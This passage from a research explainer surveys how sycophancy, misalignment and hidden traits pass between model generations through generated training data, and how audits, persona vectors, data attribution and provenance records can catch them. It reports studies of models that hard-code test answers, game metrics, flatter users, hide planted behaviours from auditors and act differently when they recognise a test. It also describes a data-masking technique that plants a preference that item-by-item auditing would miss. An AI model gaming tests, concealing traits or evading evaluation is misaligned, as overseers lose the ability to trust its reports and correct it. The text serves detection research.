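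Long and Paulo trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists while masking the 27 per cent of numbers that most strongly pushed it away from answering "elephant". The masked numbers stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. The share of "elephant" answers rose from 17 to 80 per cent. Masking the numbers that pushed towards "elephant" reduced the share to almost zero, and masking numbers at random had little effect. The first method also raised the rate for cats from 2 to 54 per cent but barely changed the rate for polar bears.

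The effect didn't depend on a few special numbers. Masking 10 per cent raised the elephant rate to 50 per cent, and masking half raised it to 92 per cent. Every number in these lists was random, so an auditor checking them one by one would find nothing wrong.

An ordinary filter is unlikely to create a preference this strong by accident. Long and Paulo chose the numbers to produce it, using a model that had already trained on the full set. When they calculated the pushes from the original model instead, masking raised the elephant rate only to 25–28 per cent. The most useful numbers also differed between models, and even between versions of the same model trained with different random seeds. They describe the work as preliminary and don't know why the method works so well. A filter that consistently favours a trait is a more realistic concern, because even a small advantage compounds over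 repeated rounds.

### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the unwanted examples but trains on them with a system prompt that explicitly requests the bad behaviour. The developer removes the prompt before people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrated the method with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary finetuning of GPT-4.1 on these answers taught it both habits. When every training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

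The likely reason is that a model learns less from text to which it already assigns a high probability. SFT raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a Spanish word normally has a probability of 1 per cent, this factor is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 95 per cent, the factor falls to 0.05, about a twentieth of its previous value. The capital letters still have a low probability, so the model continues to learn them.

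The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples substantially lowered the rate of misaligned answers in all three cases, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. But with the insecure code, a similar prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code did not reduce misalignment. The researchers also found early signs that inoculation can block subliminal learning.

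Anthropic found that inoculation stopped models from learning to cheat on programming tests but still let them learn to solve the problems. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), the company has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

Inoculation is most useful when filtering would leave too little data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) considers datasets in which most examples contain both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour. Filtering out those examples would also remove most of the wanted behaviour. Instead, the researchers inoculated them and mixed in a small clean set, which reduced the unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the wanted one than inoculation alone.

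But the developer has to know the trait well enough to request it, so developers can't inoculate this way against a trait that nobody has noticed. The request also has to work. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to produce any, possibly because the models refused. After trying ten rewordings, the researchers had more success with "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

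The trait can also remain in the model and return when a user types something similar to the training prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), even a negated version of the prompt often brought out the misbehaviour. To prevent this, Africa and Holmes used a new token as the label and removed it before deployment so that users couldn't type it. In one test, a Qwen model given the original English request produced misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time after inoculation with an English prompt and clean examples, but 0.1 per cent of the time after training with the new token. However, an attacker with access to the weights could still recover much of the misbehaviour in two of the three models tested.

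The results for sycophancy were much weaker. The table shows how often or how strongly the unwanted behaviour appeared when nobody requested it. Both forms of inoculation used the same clean examples.

| Behaviour and model | No inoculation | English prompt | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric (score out of 100), Qwen | 78.4 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Gaming a metric (score out of 100), OLMo | 44.2 | 22.2 | 18.6 |
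| Hard-coding test answers (%), Qwen | 96.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Hard-coding test answers (%), OLMo | 87.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer (%), Qwen | 29.8 | 20.1 | 27.4 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer (%), OLMo | 14.9 | 14.8 | 18.1 |

The English prompt reduced sycophancy by about a third in Qwen and hardly at all in OLMo, and the new token made OLMo slightly worse. Africa and Holmes tested only one form of sycophancy, and OLMo's rate was fairly low to begin with. The experiment also covered only one generation, so it doesn't show whether inoculation would still work if the model generated its successor's training data.

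## Which audits detect drift between generations?

The most dependable way to catch a growing trait is to run the same test on every generation and compare each model with both the first model and its predecessor. This catches only traits that someone has thought to test for and that the test's prompts bring out. Audits of the training data and of a model's internals can find some of the traits this misses, but most of these audits also require the auditor to have a trait in mind, and they produce false positives.

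### Running the same test on every generation

Suppose 5 per cent of a model's replies flatter the user, and 8 per cent of its successor's replies do. An auditor samples n replies from each model and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, known as 80 per cent power, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

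where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the power. The answer here is about 1,060 replies per model. With only 200 replies each, the chance of detecting the rise drops to about 23 per cent.

Five such 3-point rises take the rate from 5 to 20 per cent. Each rise is hard to detect by itself, and the later ones are harder. Detecting the rise from 17 to 20 per cent takes about 2,600 replies per model, whereas detecting the full rise by comparing the last model with the first takes only about 75 per model. Comparing each model with its predecessor is still useful because it can show which round of training caused a sudden change.

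False alarms become more likely as an audit tests more traits. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent when nothing has changed. Cutting the risk per test to 0.25 per cent lowers that chance to about 5 per cent, but raises the number of replies needed in the flattery example to about 2,000.

The formula also assumes that every reply is independent, which isn't true of repeated answers to the same prompt. Vo and colleagues asked each generation 20 questions, three times each. In one lineage, the owl rate at generation ten was 20 points above the original model's, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 7 to 35 points. That interval is narrow enough to show that a strong preference has survived, but far too wide to detect a rise of three points.

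*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of a fixed test. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of its models answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different objections, such as "Are you sure?" This meant that differences in knowledge couldn't be mistaken for differences in sycophancy. OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. The study compared training stages of one model, but the same design would work across generations.

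The wording of the objections also has to stay fixed. In testing, every model gave in more often when the objections named a particular wrong answer. An auditor who changed the objections, the judge or the decoding settings between generations could mistake the effect of that change for drift. Even a properly measured rise doesn't show that generated data caused it, so the auditor also needs a control model given the same amount of further training on human text.

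Fixed tests miss traits that appear only in certain contexts. The student models that preferred owls never mentioned them after the researchers removed the system prompt, and the models that Williams and colleagues trained flattered only the users who rewarded flattery. Varying the system prompt and the description of the user covers some of these cases but requires more replies.

### Auditing agents and blind exercises

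An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model over many turns and follows up on odd answers. It can find traits that nobody listed in advance. Petri, an open-source example, expands short instructions into long conversations that test a model's behaviour.

Researchers test auditors by planting a trait in a model and keeping it secret from them. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to confess it. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended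 each investigation with ten guesses.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Investigations with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| A second model that wrote many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| A second model that prompted the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that gave the target many raw texts to continue | 58.0% |
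| A version of the target with its activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools needs access to the model's activations. Across five such tools, the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but on the other groups it either fell or barely changed. The most successful tools changed how the agent prompted the model, and they helped mainly because the second model tried many prompts automatically. When the agent had to apply the same techniques one prompt at a time, it did no better than with chat alone.

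How a model had acquired its behaviour made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2 per cent when the model had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. A student that copies its teacher's replies also learns from examples, which suggests that inherited traits may be hard to find. But nobody normally trains a model to conceal a trait it picked up by accident.

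Whether Petri's summaries helped the agent depended on the trait. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 with the summaries, compared with 60 without them, because it spent less time asking its own questions and often pursued suggestions from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering produced more false leads by making models admit to faults they didn't have.

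These success rates are weak evidence of how often the agent would raise false alarms, because it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty and every model it investigated had something to find. An agent's conversations also vary too much from run to run to measure small changes, so a developer could use agents to discover possible traits and then write a fixed test for each.

### Measuring a trait in the training data

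Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find it, they prompted a model to write some responses that showed the trait and others that didn't, and used a judge to discard failed attempts. The vector is the difference between the averages:

v = average of a(responses with the trait) − average of a(responses without it)

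Here a is the list of activations as the model processes a response. The same model can then read a training example, and its score is

score = a(example) · v / ‖v‖

which measures how far the example lies along the direction. If one dataset has a higher average score for flattery than a comparable one, it should push a model further towards flattery. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far finetuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. They proposed scoring datasets in this way before training.

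*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea independently by finetuning Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the training data was mathematical, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the worst. Before any training, scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose with the wrongness of the data, and the same three traits shifted most in the finetuned models.

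The next experiment used data with no harmful content. It used two datasets for a false version of each of 12 facts about current events. One dataset came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The dataset from the instructed model caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

Ordinary filters missed both kinds of data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2 per cent, although both flagged 76 to 99 per cent of examples of bad medical and financial advice. Persona vectors gave the false datasets higher scores than matching true ones for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. They therefore detected falsehood that the judge had missed, but falsehood was an imperfect guide to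 misalignment. The two false versions had similar scores, so the vectors didn't show which would do more damage.

A high score can therefore be a false alarm, particularly if the auditor takes the vector's name too literally. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) treats named directions as working measurements, not psychological assessments. For example, an "overconfidence" vector might respond to an assertive tone without measuring whether the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy.

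Vectors can still help choose training data. *Concept Influence*, a 2026 study from the research organisation FAR.AI, used one to rank a public collection of conversations. A model trained on the "safest" 5 per cent was as capable as one trained on the whole collection and scored substantially lower for "evil".

### Tracing a trait to its examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, so developers can remove or change the examples responsible. It has worked well when those examples form an identifiable group.

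Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigated a fault that arose in OLMo 2 7B without anyone planting it. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, provided the request also included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers traced the fault as follows:

1. They took prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered after it, and averaged the difference in activations between the two responses.
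2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they calculated the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely the second difference pointed in the direction of the first.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent. Many of these pairs rewarded compliance over refusal. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses instead reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent, with a small loss in mathematical ability. Scoring the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a model judge.

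Blank and colleagues tried the same method on OLMo 3's sycophancy, and it failed even when they removed 60,000 pairs. They had found no explicit example of the behaviour in the data. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the chosen response was a better answer. Training on 75,000 random pairs from the main part of the dataset produced the full effect. If each pair contributes a little, removing 60,000 leaves more than enough to teach the trait.

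Google DeepMind identifies a general weakness in attribution methods. These methods usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples, which is close to zero when any sufficiently large part of the data would teach the same trait. Response swapping avoids the problem by replacing a large share of the responses at once.

Attribution can also seem to work when it doesn't. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted response to a nonsense word. The cause was known from a closely matched earlier experiment, in which removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 points, while removing random rollouts had no effect. The attribution methods found the responsible training steps more than four times as often as chance would. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did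 at least as well in two of three runs. For individual rollouts, a new batch of responses from the same model could reverse the result.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that attribution scores can identify data that raises or lowers misalignment, but the most influential examples differ between models, so a list of suspect examples from one generation might be of little use for the next. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data. Harmless examples can also get high scores. In Rosser and Lee's mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, 1,751 of the 6,000 examples deleted by the gradient-based method were ordinary conversations, while the model judge deleted 163 ordinary conversations.

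### Comparing a model with its predecessor from the inside

An auditor can also use a persona vector to compare two generations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* has the original model read both sets of replies:

shift = average of [a₀(new reply) − a₀(old reply)] · v / standard deviation of [a₀(old reply) · v]

Here a₀ is the original model's activations, the two replies answer the same prompt, and v has length 1. Using one fixed reader model keeps the measurement consistent across generations, but it detects only changes in the text. To detect changes inside the new model, the auditor has to use that model's own activations. The two measurements can differ widely. On a direction associated with acting as an assistant, one finetuned model shifted by about 0.06 standard deviations when measured with the fixed reader and 0.63 when measured with its own activations.

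For the comparison to make sense, the direction must have the same meaning in both models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions from checkpoints of a base model and added them to the activations of a later chat model. The "evil" direction reliably strengthened that trait when taken from any tested checkpoint after about 2.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, but usually did not when taken from an earlier one. So a direction can remain useful through a lot of further training, but a successor with a new pretraining run would probably need a new direction.

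Internal measurements can find traits that don't show in behaviour. For example, the probe built by Vo and colleagues detected a difference in students that never mentioned owls. An auditor without the original teachers has weaker options. Vo and colleagues also built a direction from the base model alone, using prompts about owls, but by generation ten its reading was no longer clearly above zero in two of the three lineages. A direction that compared owls with dolphins stayed positive, but the decoy direction built only from dolphin prompts gave readings of similar size.

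Auditors can also compare models without choosing a trait first. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after finetuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Goodfire grouped prompts and training pairs that involved similar changes in activations, and one group revealed the increase in compliance with harmful requests. Goodfire doesn't claim that this method would have uncovered the link with formatting instructions.

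A third approach is to train a new model, the student, on the suspect model's ordinary answers and then question the student. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) did this with 14 of the AuditBench models in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. Under the most direct questioning, 22 per cent of the original models' answers disclosed the hidden behaviour, compared with 65 per cent of the students' answers at the point in training when their disclosure rate was highest. Given three answers, an auditor model that hadn't been told the behaviour identified at least its topic 78 per cent of the time for students and 38 per cent for the originals.

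False confessions were rare for most behaviours. For 12 of the 14, the student of a teacher with no planted trait appeared to confess in at most 1.5 per cent of answers. The rate was 16.5 per cent for each of the other two, self-promotion and a wish to make users emotionally attached. The gains were much smaller when the student came from a different pretrained base than the teacher. In a lineage, each generation is a student of the one before it, so questioning a new model may also reveal something about its predecessor.

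### Testing the model that wrote the data

A provenance record lists which model wrote each training example, so a developer can test that model for a trait instead of searching the text for signs of it. Gisler and colleagues suggest this approach because their filters did not stop preferences from passing through faithful paraphrases.

The evidence for it is fairly good in the case of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues used nine teacher models in different combinations to write the chosen and rejected responses for 15 DPO runs. They then compared each student's sycophancy with

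ln(s_C / s_R)

Here s_C and s_R are how often the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses, respectively, gave in to the user. This logarithm alone accounted for 76 per cent of the variation among students. When Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and the much less sycophantic Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the student gave in 35 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent when the labels were reversed.

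A record for preference data has to name both the model that wrote the chosen responses and the model that wrote the rejected ones. If both have a sycophancy rate of 20 per cent, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their rates is zero, but if the model that wrote the rejected responses has a rate of 1 per cent, it is about 3. Testing only the model that wrote the chosen responses would miss this difference. Blank and colleagues couldn't do the calculation for the original Tülu 3 preference data because the dataset doesn't specify which model wrote each response.

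Records of which model wrote each response can also guide the removal of training data. Twenty models wrote the responses in OLMo 2's preference data, and removing those from the four most problematic models reduced harmful compliance by 84 per cent, more than any removal of individually ranked pairs. The records should also include each model's base model, since hidden traits pass much more readily between models with the same base.

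If nobody kept records, a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's word choices, may help. Vo and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sander and colleagues that traces of a watermark persist in a student model trained on the watermarked text. The traces are too weak for standard detectors, but a purpose-built test can find them.

Testing the teacher, the model that writes the training data, can't detect a trait that arises later, when a judge or user selects among its responses. It can also raise false alarms, since the student trained on those responses doesn't always acquire the teacher's traits at full strength. In Google DeepMind's experiments, students were consistently less likely than their teachers to doubt the date.

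### What developers report

The large developers already compare new models with earlier ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report published with the model, states that Opus 5 did better on an automated behavioural audit than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The Mythos 5.1 card describes that model as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which model it is compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking, the previous model of that type, as its main baseline.

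Some of the comparisons cover traits that self-training could amplify. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to excessively discouraging or moralising replies. A test for flattery alone would have missed the second change. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly to earlier models on prompts about bias. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether models give higher ratings to transcripts labelled as Claude's work. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

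These results show how released models differ, but not whether a trait came from a predecessor's data. Finding out would require training a second model without that data, or at least testing the models that generated it. Developers sometimes trace a fault to its source. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

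Behavioural comparisons may also become less reliable as models improve. Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and tests and real use seemed largely separable in its internal representations. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. But if a later generation behaved better whenever it recognised a test, its scores could improve while its behaviour with users stayed the same.

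Outsiders can do little to check such claims from the system cards alone. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was but did not test the models.

### Matching the audit to the trait

| Trait | Test for every generation | What the test can miss | Likely false alarm | Useful second audit |
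|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Confidence minus accuracy on fixed questions with known answers, alongside ECE | Unjustified certainty on questions with no agreed answer | A change in how the software calculates confidence | Score each round's data on an overconfidence vector, using the original model as reader |
| Sycophancy | Fixed objections to answers that every generation gets right, plus requests for personal advice | Flattery that only certain users or long conversations bring out | New wording that makes every model yield more often | Run the same test on the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses |
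| Social bias | Identical prompts that differ only in the group they mention, plus the mix of viewpoints in free writing | Groups and subjects outside the prompts | Chance movement in small groups, or a change that further training on human text would also cause | Count groups and viewpoints in each round's training data |
| Hidden traits | An auditing agent, followed by a fixed test of whatever it finds, with several system prompts | Traits that none of the prompts trigger | Confessions to faults the model doesn't have, or a probe that also responds to unrelated concepts | Compare activations with the first model's, and check which models and bases produced the data |
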